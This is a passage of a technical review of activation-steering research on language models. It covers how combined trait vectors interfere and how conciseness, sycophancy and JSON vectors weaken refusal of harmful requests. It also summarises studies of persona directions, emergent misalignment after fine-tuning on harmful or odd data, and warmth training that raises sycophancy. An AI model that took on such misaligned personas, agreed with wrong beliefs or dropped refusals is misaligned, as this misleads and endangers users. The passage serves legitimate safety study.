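If traits were independent directions, adding their vectors would produce all the traits at once. Subbiah and colleagues tested this on pairs of styles, using five ways of combining the vectors. Compared with steering each style alone, the average trait score fell by 20 to 40 points in Qwen and by 16 to 26 in Llama. With four styles at once, most methods produced little or none of the intended styles in emails and summaries.

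Part of the loss comes from how vectors combine. Adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length keeps each at full strength but makes the combined vector about 1.4 times as long, which can make the text incoherent. Averaging them keeps the combined vector shorter but halves the strength of each. Consistent with this, scaling the vectors to the same length and averaging them kept coherence between 76 and 97, while removing any overlap and adding them at full strength reduced it to 37 in Qwen and 56 in Llama.

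Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at the greatest strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both weakened sharply in 40, all of which combined two steerable traits. Natural traits weakened less, probably because the model shows them without a vector.

It is unclear how well the angle between two vectors predicts whether they will combine. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding vectors succeeded when they were nearly perpendicular. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the average cosine was 0.24 for pairs in which both traits weakened, 0.13 for pairs in which both stayed strong, and −0.02 for pairs in which one suppressed the other. So a cosine near zero, which means the vectors are nearly perpendicular, didn't always keep both traits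 strong. Some pairs that included a trait other than style also failed, with "evil" collapsing when paired with either sarcasm or sycophancy.

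## What else changes when one trait is steered

Steering one trait usually changes others, and this holds for alignment-relevant traits and at least one style. A vector that shortens replies also reduces how often Qwen2.5-7B refuses harmful requests, by almost as much as a sycophancy vector does. Vectors for different values are related to one another roughly as psychologists' theories of human values predict, but nobody appears to have run a comparable test on styles.

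### Measuring side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered one safety-related trait at a time and tested the model on the others. They measured entanglement as the root mean square change in the scores they weren't trying to alter:

Entanglement = √[ (1/n) × Σ (steered score − original score)² ]

Here n is the number of untargeted tests. Suppose steering changes the scores on three such tests by +1, −5 and +7 percentage points. The squares are 1, 25 and 49, which average 25, so the entanglement is the square root of 25, or 5 points. The ordinary average of the changes is only 1 point, because the gains and losses mostly cancel. Squaring prevents this, but it also counts an improvement as much as a loss, and chance variation in the scores always adds to the total.

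The team deliberately did not adjust these changes for each test's starting score. Dividing each change by the room left for improvement would have made a 1-point change on a test where the model already scored 99% count as much as a 100-point change on a test where it scored 0%.

The researchers used five steering methods to make Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refuse less, hallucinate less or show less demographic bias. Whichever they targeted, entanglement was highest for moral and political judgment and for social behaviours such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. It exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%.

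In the worst cases, social behaviours degraded by 76% and commonsense morality by 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. These are extremes from many combinations of method, model and target, so we can infer little from them about a typical case.

The most consistent effect of suppressing refusal was to worsen social behaviours, including sycophancy. It also badly damaged Llama's commonsense morality but had a negligible effect on Qwen's. Reblitz-Richardson similarly found that removing the refusal direction made Llama-3.1-8B less accurate on moral judgments but barely affected OLMo-3-7B.

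Siu and colleagues hypothesize that entanglement may come from superposition, in which a model packs more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions, so pushing on one concept moves others. Entanglement also depends partly on how researchers apply a vector. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target cases could suppress refusal as effectively as steering strongly on every prompt, with fewer side effects. The team didn't steer any styles, so we can't tell from its benchmark whether values are more entangled than styles.

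### A length vector that weakens refusal

Li and Kasneci (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* They steered Qwen2.5-7B with vectors for several alignment-relevant traits and with a conciseness vector, which mainly changes reply length.

Steering the model towards conciseness raised its average rate of compliance with harmful requests by 8.0 percentage points, from 24.5%, across seven test settings. Most of these settings used prompts designed to get past refusals. On plain harmful requests, compliance rose by only 2.2 points, from 2.4%, and in one setting it fell. So the vector mostly made refusal easier to overcome, and the model still refused most plainly worded requests.

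In the same tests, a sycophancy vector raised compliance by 10.6 points and a vector for preferring immediate rewards raised it by 4.2. The conciseness vector's side effect therefore falls between those of two alignment-relevant traits. This is evidence against the idea that only values are linked to refusal, but it covers one style in one model. The vectors may also differ in length, and separating the effect of length from that of direction would require a comparison with a random vector of the same length.

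Other format changes have side effects too. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found that a vector for producing JSON, a structured data format, weakened refusal in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. Fine-tuning on a response style can also affect other behavior, and *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports such effects on answers to ambiguous questions.

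Li and Kasneci largely avoided weakening refusal when they steered for conciseness. They removed a learned direction from the conciseness vector, then scaled the result back to the vector's original length. They optimised the direction so that the steered model would still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, while the vector kept its intended effect. With the corrected vector, compliance with harmful requests fell to 12.3 points below the unsteered level. The vector shortened replies about as much as before (by 10.91 on the study's length measure, compared with 10.69), and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by only 0.8 points. Removing two, four or eight directions worked no better than removing one.

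Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that damages safety can be separated from the part that produces the intended effect. But compliance fell well below its original level after the correction, whereas removing only a damaging part should have returned it to that level. Subtracting a learned direction can also make a model more likely to refuse.

For example, suppose the first number in a vector stands for brevity and the second for refusal. The vector (1, 0) promotes brevity and doesn't affect refusal. If r is (0.6, −0.8), subtracting the vector's component along r gives (0.64, 0.48), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) after rescaling. The corrected vector promotes refusal, although the original had no refusal component. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a vector can shorten replies without weakening refusal, but weaker evidence that the original vector contained a separate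 part that weakened it.

### How perpendicular vectors can interact

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the conciseness result. The researchers built vectors for the language of a reply, for conciseness, and for complying with requests the model would normally refuse. The three vectors were close to perpendicular in two Llama-3.1 models (8B and 70B) and two Qwen2.5 models (14B and 32B), apart from a slight overlap between language and conciseness in late layers.

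Kang and colleagues propose that vectors combine well when they are perpendicular. In all four models, the language and compliance vectors together outperformed a prompt asking for both changes. The language and conciseness vectors together generally did worse than the equivalent prompt. All three vectors together did better than prompting, though results varied widely between languages.

Combinations that include compliance look better in the comparison with prompting because the models often refused when a prompt asked them to comply. The pattern may therefore result as much from weak prompts as from the angles between vectors.

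The two studies don't conflict directly. Kang and colleagues didn't measure how the conciseness vector alone affects refusal, and they didn't test Qwen2.5-7B, the model in which Li and Kasneci found the effect. A vector could also be perpendicular to the refusal direction at the layer where researchers add it and still weaken refusal later in the model.

Steering one trait can change another even if their directions are perpendicular at the layer where the vector is added, because a later layer may read one direction and write to the other. Suppose a vector raises the brevity reading by 4 and leaves the refusal reading unchanged. If a later layer subtracts a quarter of the brevity reading from the refusal reading, the refusal reading falls by 1.

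Normalisation can have a similar effect. Models of this type rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention and MLP part. Suppose an activation has a refusal component of 3 and a perpendicular component of 4 for everything else. Its length is 5, and the refusal component is 60% of that. Adding a vector of length 12, perpendicular to both components, increases the length to 13. The refusal component is still 3, but that is now only 23% of the length, so after rescaling, the next part of the model receives a weaker refusal signal. Real steering vectors are usually smaller relative to the activation, but the example shows how even a random vector could weaken refusal.

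Something similar may explain why three of Yap's nearly perpendicular agent vectors had much the same effect.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

The angle between a steering vector and the refusal direction can still predict side effects well. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and coordinating with other AI systems. They tested them on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised compliance with harmful requests by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%.

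For each vector, the team compared this side effect with the vector's cosine similarity to the standard refusal direction. Vectors pointing away from refusal made the model more compliant, and those pointing towards it made the model refuse more. In five of the six models, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in the test setting with the clearest effects. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained only 2%.

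Li and colleagues conclude that a vector's angle matters more than what the trait means, and they call the mechanism "not semantic but geometric". For example, the vector for coordinating with other AI systems pointed towards refusal and made the models refuse more, although the trait has no obvious connection to refusal. However, a vector's angle may itself reflect meaning. Sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests both involve going along with what the user wants, so their directions may overlap because the behaviours are related.

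To test whether the overlap causes the side effect, the team removed the refusal component from each vector before steering. This reduced the average change in compliance by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B. So although the overlap predicts most of the differences between vectors, it directly causes only a modest part of their effect. One explanation is that a vector opposed to the standard refusal direction also tends to oppose other refusal directions, such as those Wollschläger and colleagues found. Later layers may also recreate the removed component.

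Li and Kasneci compared this correction with their learned one, using vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Model | No steering | Original vectors | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
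| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The learned directions for the three behaviours were related but not identical, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of these directions from a sycophancy vector, the vector raised compliance by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. Different traits therefore seem to weaken refusal partly through a shared component and partly in ways specific to each trait.

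It is less clear whether overlap explains the conciseness result. In the larger Qwen models that Kang and colleagues studied, the conciseness and compliance vectors were nearly perpendicular. If the same is true of Qwen2.5-7B, later layers or other refusal directions probably explain more of the effect than direct overlap with the standard refusal direction.

### Do values have a structure that styles lack?

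Styles affect one another as well as refusal. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, prompted GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to show 12 features, such as politeness or conciseness, one at a time. A judge model compared each reply with one written without the instruction. It rated the concise reply as more expert than the ordinary one in only 25.6% of comparisons. Many of the features could be grouped by their effect on length, with "detailed", "outgoing" and "expert" producing longer replies and "concise" and "efficient" producing shorter ones.

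The team also tried to repair these side effects by steering Llama with an expertise vector while telling it to be concise. The share of comparisons in which the reply seemed more expert rose from 28.1% to 66.0%, but the share in which it seemed more concise fell from 81.2% to 36.7%. Styles are therefore linked to one another, and length seems to be an important part of how they are linked.

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering vectors for values follow the circle proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The circle places compatible human values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, benevolence is near universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, while self-direction conflicts with conformity.

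They used a version of the theory with 20 values spaced 18° apart. For two values k steps apart on the circle, the predicted similarity is

T = cos(18° × k)

Neighbouring values should have a cosine similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposite values, ten steps apart, −1. The team built a vector for each of the 20 values, subtracted the average of all 20 from each, and compared the cosines between the resulting vectors with these predictions.

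In Qwen3.5-9B before post-training, the rank correlation with the theory was 0.46 for difference-in-means vectors, 0.51 for a method based on sparse autoencoders, and 0.22 for raw activations. Vectors optimised to make the model choose particular answers had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.12, although they steered the intended value about as well. A vector can therefore promote a value without reflecting how that value relates to others.

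A correlation of 0.51 is moderate, so many pairs of values do not fit the pattern. Some of the match could also come from the examples, because many of the source arguments expressed more than one value. When the team favoured examples labelled with a single value, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two kinds of method remained. The match was closer in larger models of the same family and weaker after post-training. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, the two best correlations were 0.33 and 0.24.

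Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of 20 values and measured the effect on the other 19. Some vectors strongly affect every value, and some values are easy to influence, so the team subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change to isolate the relationship between each pair. With vectors built from activation differences, compatible values tended to rise relative to those averages and opposing values tended to fall. The optimised vectors showed little of this pattern. Because these changes are relative, an opposing value could still have become stronger, but by less than the averages would predict.

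The vectors therefore carry some information about how values relate to one another. But a model trained on human writing would probably learn relations between any familiar set of concepts, including tones such as warm, friendly and hostile. We can't conclude that this kind of structure is special to values unless researchers run the same test on a set of styles, predicting in advance how those styles relate.

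### How the examples create or remove overlap

The relations between value vectors also depend heavily on how researchers build them. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied 21 organisational values, such as innovation and confidentiality, in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Most workplace decisions involve several of these values at once. When the team built vectors by contrasting responses that followed all the relevant values with responses that violated them all, the vectors for different values were nearly identical (average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94) and mainly captured whether a response complied in general.

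To separate the values, the team generated two responses to each scenario, one with a prompt that listed all the relevant values and one with a prompt that left out the target value. It kept a pair only if a judge model found that the first response followed the target value and the second didn't, while both followed at least half of the other values. The average absolute cosine fell to 0.09 in Qwen, 0.10 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi.

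This fits with the Schwartz result. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all their vectors before comparing them, which removes any signal the values share. Without that step, different values might have looked much more alike.

Noise may explain some of the lower overlap in Mittal and colleagues' vectors. Only 384 pairs passed the checks in Qwen, or about 18 per value, and estimation errors can make directions based on so few examples look perpendicular. But noise probably doesn't explain all of it, because Phi and Mistral had similar numbers of pairs and the overlap was still much higher in Phi.

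Lower overlap didn't give independent control of the values. The team steered towards one value at a time and divided the average change in that value by the average size of the change in the others. A ratio above 1 means that steering affected the target more than the rest. The ratios were −0.53 in Qwen, −0.14 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi. Random variation inflates the measured changes in the other values and so pulls the ratio towards zero, but the negative ratios mean that compliance with the target value fell on average.

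## Characters that join a style to a set of values

When researchers shortened a model's replies, they also weakened its refusals, and a casual prompt was associated with more agreement. One explanation is that a model represents whole characters, each with a way of speaking and a set of values, so changing either tends to change the other. This would be a third answer to how models encode values and styles, but the evidence supports only a weak version of it. Models associate some styles with some values, but researchers can also train a model to pick up a style without most of the bad behaviour that came with it.

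A pirate in a novel has a distinctive vocabulary and few scruples about theft. A model that learns to continue such stories has to predict both, and representing the pirate may be an efficient way to do so. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

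If a model represents characters that join a style to a set of values, those characters should differ along fairly few directions, and each direction should mix style with values. Training the model on either one should also shift the other. The main rival explanation is that styles and values have separate directions, which are correlated because human writers often pair certain styles with certain values. Steering one could then disturb the other even if the model did not represent characters as such.

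### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost. The models answered 240 questions under every prompt, and a judge model checked whether they had taken on the role. Averaging the activations over the accepted replies gave a vector for each role.

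The team then applied principal component analysis to these vectors. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance. That is a small number for models whose activations have thousands of dimensions, but averaging over hundreds of replies also removes most of the variation in content. In ordinary conversations, the components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance.

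The leading component was much the same in all three models. Roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan lay towards one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant towards the other. The models' default character was close to the second extreme on this component but nearer the middle on the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as another difference in means:

a = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

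They repeated the mapping with 240 traits instead of roles, and the leading component again mixed manner with disposition. Traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm were at one end, and traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other. The traits least like Gemma's default character included both "poetic" and "petty".

The character account predicts this, but the choice of roles could also produce it. Bards differ from consultants in both their job and their poetic speech, so any direction that separates the two roles will partly reflect poetic style. A better test would vary style and values independently, using honest and dishonest versions of both bards and consultants. Register may also be partly separate. In Gemma, the second principal component ran from informal roles such as bartender to systematic ones such as theorist, and principal components are always perpendicular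 to each other.

### What moves along the axis

Steering experiments give more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues picked 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually still describe themselves as AI when playing these roles, but they took on other identities when steered moderately away from the assistant. Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to invent non-human identities, while Llama took on human and non-human ones equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. So a single vector can change both who a model claims to be and how it writes, though the literary style appeared mainly at strengths that had already changed the identity.

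Values are more loosely tied to the axis. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful replies when prompted to play a harmful character. The team also had models play a role in one turn and then asked a harmful question in the next. The second reply was harmful more often when the first lay further from the assistant, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave harmful replies more often. The axis therefore seems to measure departure from the usual character, and the values depend on which character replaces it.

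A user can move a model away from its assistant character without asking it to play a role. Requests for a particular authorial voice had this effect, as did emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature. But most conversations about writing stayed within the assistant's normal range, so a change of style doesn't usually move the model far.

The axis seems to exist before post-training. When the team applied the chat models' axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, completions of "My job is to" shifted towards helpful professions such as therapist and consultant. The main components in base Gemma were also nearly identical to those in the chat version, but this is weaker evidence because the team computed both sets from the same replies, which the chat version had written.

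The assistant persona doesn't have a single direction either. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built a separate assistant axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Noise explains little of this difference, since two independent estimates of the same language's axis had a cosine of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili. But steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis did, so fairly different directions had similar effects, as with authors' styles and refusal.

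### Persona vectors and prompted values

The Assistant Axis extends the method of persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure can produce the contrasting replies from only a plain-language description of a trait. Researchers can use the vector to steer a model and to monitor whether it is drifting towards the trait.

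The descriptions can themselves combine style with values. For instance, *SYNC* (2026) defines hallucination to include both inventing details and asserting them as settled facts. Inventing details concerns honesty, while asserting them confidently is partly a matter of tone. A vector built from that definition may contain both honesty and tone even if the model represents them separately.

Prompts are another source of overlap. When researchers tell a model to show a trait, the resulting vector may include a component for following such instructions, which could also explain the Style Modulation Heads. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested for such a component in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* by comparing the values a model expresses by default with those a prompt tells it to express. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and other models thousands of real user queries, once with no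 system prompt and once with a prompt to prioritise one of ten human values, such as achievement or benevolence. A judge model sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value, and the team computed one vector from each condition.

In Qwen2.5-7B, across five languages, the default vectors raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points, and the prompted vectors raised them by 2.21. The team then removed from each vector its component along the other. What remained of the default vectors raised scores by only 0.47, while what remained of the prompted vectors raised them by 1.62. The prompted vectors therefore contain something that the default vectors lack and that affects the model's answers.

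Much of what prompting adds to the default vector isn't specific to any value. For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the default vector from the prompted one. The ten differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.48. Steering along their average made models more likely to follow unrelated instructions, such as to mark gender in translations, and to obey prompts that conflicted with their safety training. So part of a prompted persona vector probably represents obedience to the prompt. Studies that elicit a pirate and a liar with system prompts will overstate how much the two characters have in common.

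Obedience doesn't account for all of the overlap, though. The components that default and prompted vectors share reproduced the broad layout of Schwartz's circle of values, while the differences between the two kinds of vector did not.

The wording also depended on where a value vector came from. Steering with the remainder of the default vectors produced text in which 40% of two-word sequences were distinct. With the remainder of the prompted vectors, the figure was 20%, and obvious words such as "excellence" and "goal" were more common. The gap was only about two percentage points with the full vectors. A prompted value vector therefore carries some vocabulary along with the value, which makes it harder to compare value and style cleanly.

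### Why training one trait could change another

Training provides a different test, because it can reward one trait without mentioning the other. In a simplified example, suppose that a model's style and values each depend on a shared character component, c, and a component of their own:

style = c + s
values = c + v

All three components start at zero. Fitting the training data requires style to rise by 1, and the data contains nothing about values. Many combinations of changes to the components would fit, but in a linear model like this one, the usual training method finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. That gives c = 0.5 and s = 0.5, so values also shift by 0.5. If the data also requires values to stay at zero, the solution becomes c = 1/3, s = 2/3 and v = −1/3. The model then learns the style without a visible change in values, but its character component still rises to 1/3.

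Real models are far more complicated, but the example shows how a style could affect values that don't appear in the data. It also shows that style and values can be separated in a model's behaviour without being separate inside the model.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case comes from training on harmful content rather than on a style. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to someone who wanted quick money. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only when the prompt and the harmful content both fall outside the subject of the fine-tuning and a loss of ability does not explain the change.

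Gupta and colleagues tested whether harmless data could have the same effect. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music, colours and architecture. On eight open-ended questions, 5.88% of its coherent replies were misaligned. The figure was 4.52% after fine-tuning on 200 correct, harmless answers with a scatological theme, such as advice about manure. Another study had reported 4.01% after training on harmful code.

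The character account offers one explanation: odd tastes suggest an odd person, and the model adopts more of that person's traits than the data shows. But unpopular tastes are preferences rather than ways of writing, so this is only indirect evidence about style. Nearly a quarter of the replies from the model trained on aesthetic preferences failed the coherence test. Gupta and colleagues note that their results can't distinguish a change of character from weakened safety training or a loss of ability.

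The similarity to harmful code also depends on which study we use for comparison. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers, and 23% to 27% of its replies to open-ended questions were misaligned. After training on sound answers in the same fields, at most 0.4% were misaligned. Training on odd tastes therefore seems to cause more misalignment than training on ordinary harmless data but much less than training on bad advice, although the two teams' training set-ups differed.

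Small differences between these rates mean little because the rates depend on how the replies are scored. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same replies from the model trained on aesthetic preferences, its misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The rate varied with which of two judge models they used, whether they took the judge's single most likely score or a weighted average, and whether they counted or excluded replies that scored exactly at the threshold.

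### Features for sarcasm and villainy

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied an SAE to GPT-4o before and after training it on bad advice. They then steered with each of the features that had become more active. A "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. They had trained the SAE on pretraining text, so fine-tuning probably strengthened something the model had already learned from that text.

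In a related experiment, they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving bad advice. Its written reasoning sometimes included references to adopting a "bad boy persona". This fits the character account unusually well, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what causes its reply.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and requests to drop restrictions more active, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity less active. Sarcasm is a tone and manipulation is a form of dishonesty, so the fine-tuning affected both style and values.

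However, most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, and a large change didn't predict a large effect. The team chose about 30 plausible features per model for steering, and about 20% of them caused misalignment. Random features from the same pool almost never did. One feature in Gemma 3, for a harmful character without restrictions, made 62% of replies misaligned, more than fine-tuning had. Most of the effective features concerned the pursuit of power and control. The increase in sarcasm may therefore accompany a change of character without causing it.

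The form of the training text also mattered. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material did. This may be because only the pairs show an assistant behaving badly.

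### Is there one bad character?

If different kinds of training bring out the same misaligned character, the resulting models should misbehave in much the same way. Domingues and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measuring eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out test questions that overlapped with the training subject, and compared most of the fine-tuned models with versions trained on the same prompts but with harmless answers.

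Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often had very different profiles. This is evidence against explaining everything with one general "evil" direction. The result is compatible with several bad characters, but adding a new character for each profile explains little unless researchers can predict which values will accompany which training data.

Recovery from misalignment can also look simpler than it is. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 200 harmless examples restored a model trained on insecure code, as if the usual character were easy to select again. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, where 40 examples of sound financial advice sharply reduced misalignment. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared after the team matched their lengths.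 A difference in length had looked like a change in values, though the finding doesn't show that length causes misalignment in the first place.

### Warmth, errors and agreement

The most direct test of whether style affects values is to train a model on a style and measure its honesty or deference. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style, instructing it to preserve the meaning and facts, and fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies.

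The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. The increase for wrong beliefs is larger than the average increase, so the warm models had become more deferential as well as less accurate.

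The team's controls rule out several simpler explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. In the most important control, the team trained Qwen, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the result isn't a general effect of fine-tuning or of changing style.

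This is strong evidence that training on a manner can change an alignment-relevant trait. It is less clear that warmth is purely a manner, because the team's definition of warm language included validating the user, which is already close to agreeing. The rewriting may also have introduced some deference, although the team checked a sample of 50 messages against the originals. Human writing often pairs warmth with tact about unwelcome facts, so correlated directions and a shared character would both predict this outcome. The study measured only behaviour, which leaves both explanations open.

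Warmth training did not change every value, since the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training weakens resistance to prompts designed to get past refusals. The two findings may be compatible, since the conciseness vector in Qwen2.5-7B also weakened refusal mostly under such prompts. Cheung and Yang then trained models on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users to test whether the weakness comes from warmth itself or from how researchers build the training data. Warmth that a model learns alongside disagreement may have different side effects.

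### Learning the style without the values

If a character joined style and values inseparably, a model couldn't learn a style from harmful text without also learning to be harmful. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach only the style to Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. They took 18,447 conversations containing risky advice on money, medicine and extreme sports, and made four versions of them, with the answers in German, capitals, Shakespearean English or a poetic style.

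Before fine-tuning, the team trained the base model on invented documents about AI systems that behave unsafely only in a special context, marked by a made-up token. They then fine-tuned it on the risky advice with a system prompt that placed the model in that context, and tested it without the token. The comparison model received the same system prompts but not the documents. The table shows average misalignment rates across the four styles and an unstyled version.

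| Training and test prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Documents, prompt mentions "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Documents, prompt mentions "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Documents, prompt mentions "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

With an ordinary prompt, misalignment fell by more than half, while all four styles still carried over to some extent. Style and values were therefore separable, even though every styled training example had combined them.

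Inoculation prompting is a simpler method in which researchers fine-tune the model with a system prompt describing it as an assistant that gives harmful advice, then remove the prompt. It reduced risky advice more than the documents did, had a similar effect on other misalignment, and better preserved capitals and poetic style. Both methods preserved German and Shakespearean English about equally well.

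But the last three rows of the table show that the harmful behaviour remained. None of those prompts contained the made-up token, yet each brought back much of the misalignment. Before the risky-advice training, the same prompts had produced almost none. The model had learned both the style and the harmful behaviour, but had tied only the harmful behaviour to a context. This resembles the simplified example in which visible values stay fixed while the character component moves, although O'Brien and colleagues didn't examine the model's activations.

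The result also depends on the set-up. The documents had no consistent effect in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and in a 550-billion-parameter one they clearly reduced only the broader misalignment. In the 120-billion-parameter model, documents about harmless behaviour in the special context, such as relating every question to baking, also reduced misalignment, though by less.

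The choice of styles also made separation easier. German and capital letters have no natural connection with bad advice, so a model is unlikely to assign them to the same character as the advice. Sarcasm would be a harder case, because harmful advice strengthens sarcasm features even when nobody asks for sarcasm. If a model trained on sarcastic harmful advice learned the sarcasm as readily as it learns German, while the harm stayed blocked, that would be much stronger evidence against a shared character.

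## Whether alignment training teaches more than a style

O'Brien and colleagues tried to give a model a style without the values that came with it. According to an influential hypothesis, ordinary post-training does something similar, teaching a model an assistant's style and little else. If so, refusal and honesty might be part of that style. Post-training does change few of the words a model would produce, and it leaves the truth direction largely unchanged from pretraining. But it also creates most of the refusal direction, and it can change whether a model's answers match what the model represents as true.

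### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model gains its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when interacting with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means turning a text predictor into a helpful assistant, so it covers much more than honesty and refusal.

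If alignment training mostly teaches a style, a small set of examples should be enough to teach it. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and Google Bard's 58% of the time.

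This is good evidence that most of the model's abilities come from pretraining. But the 1,000 examples may have taught more than a style, because a few examples can also teach a model what to say. Thirteen of the 1,000 were full or partial refusals that gave reasons. After training, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

### Which words change

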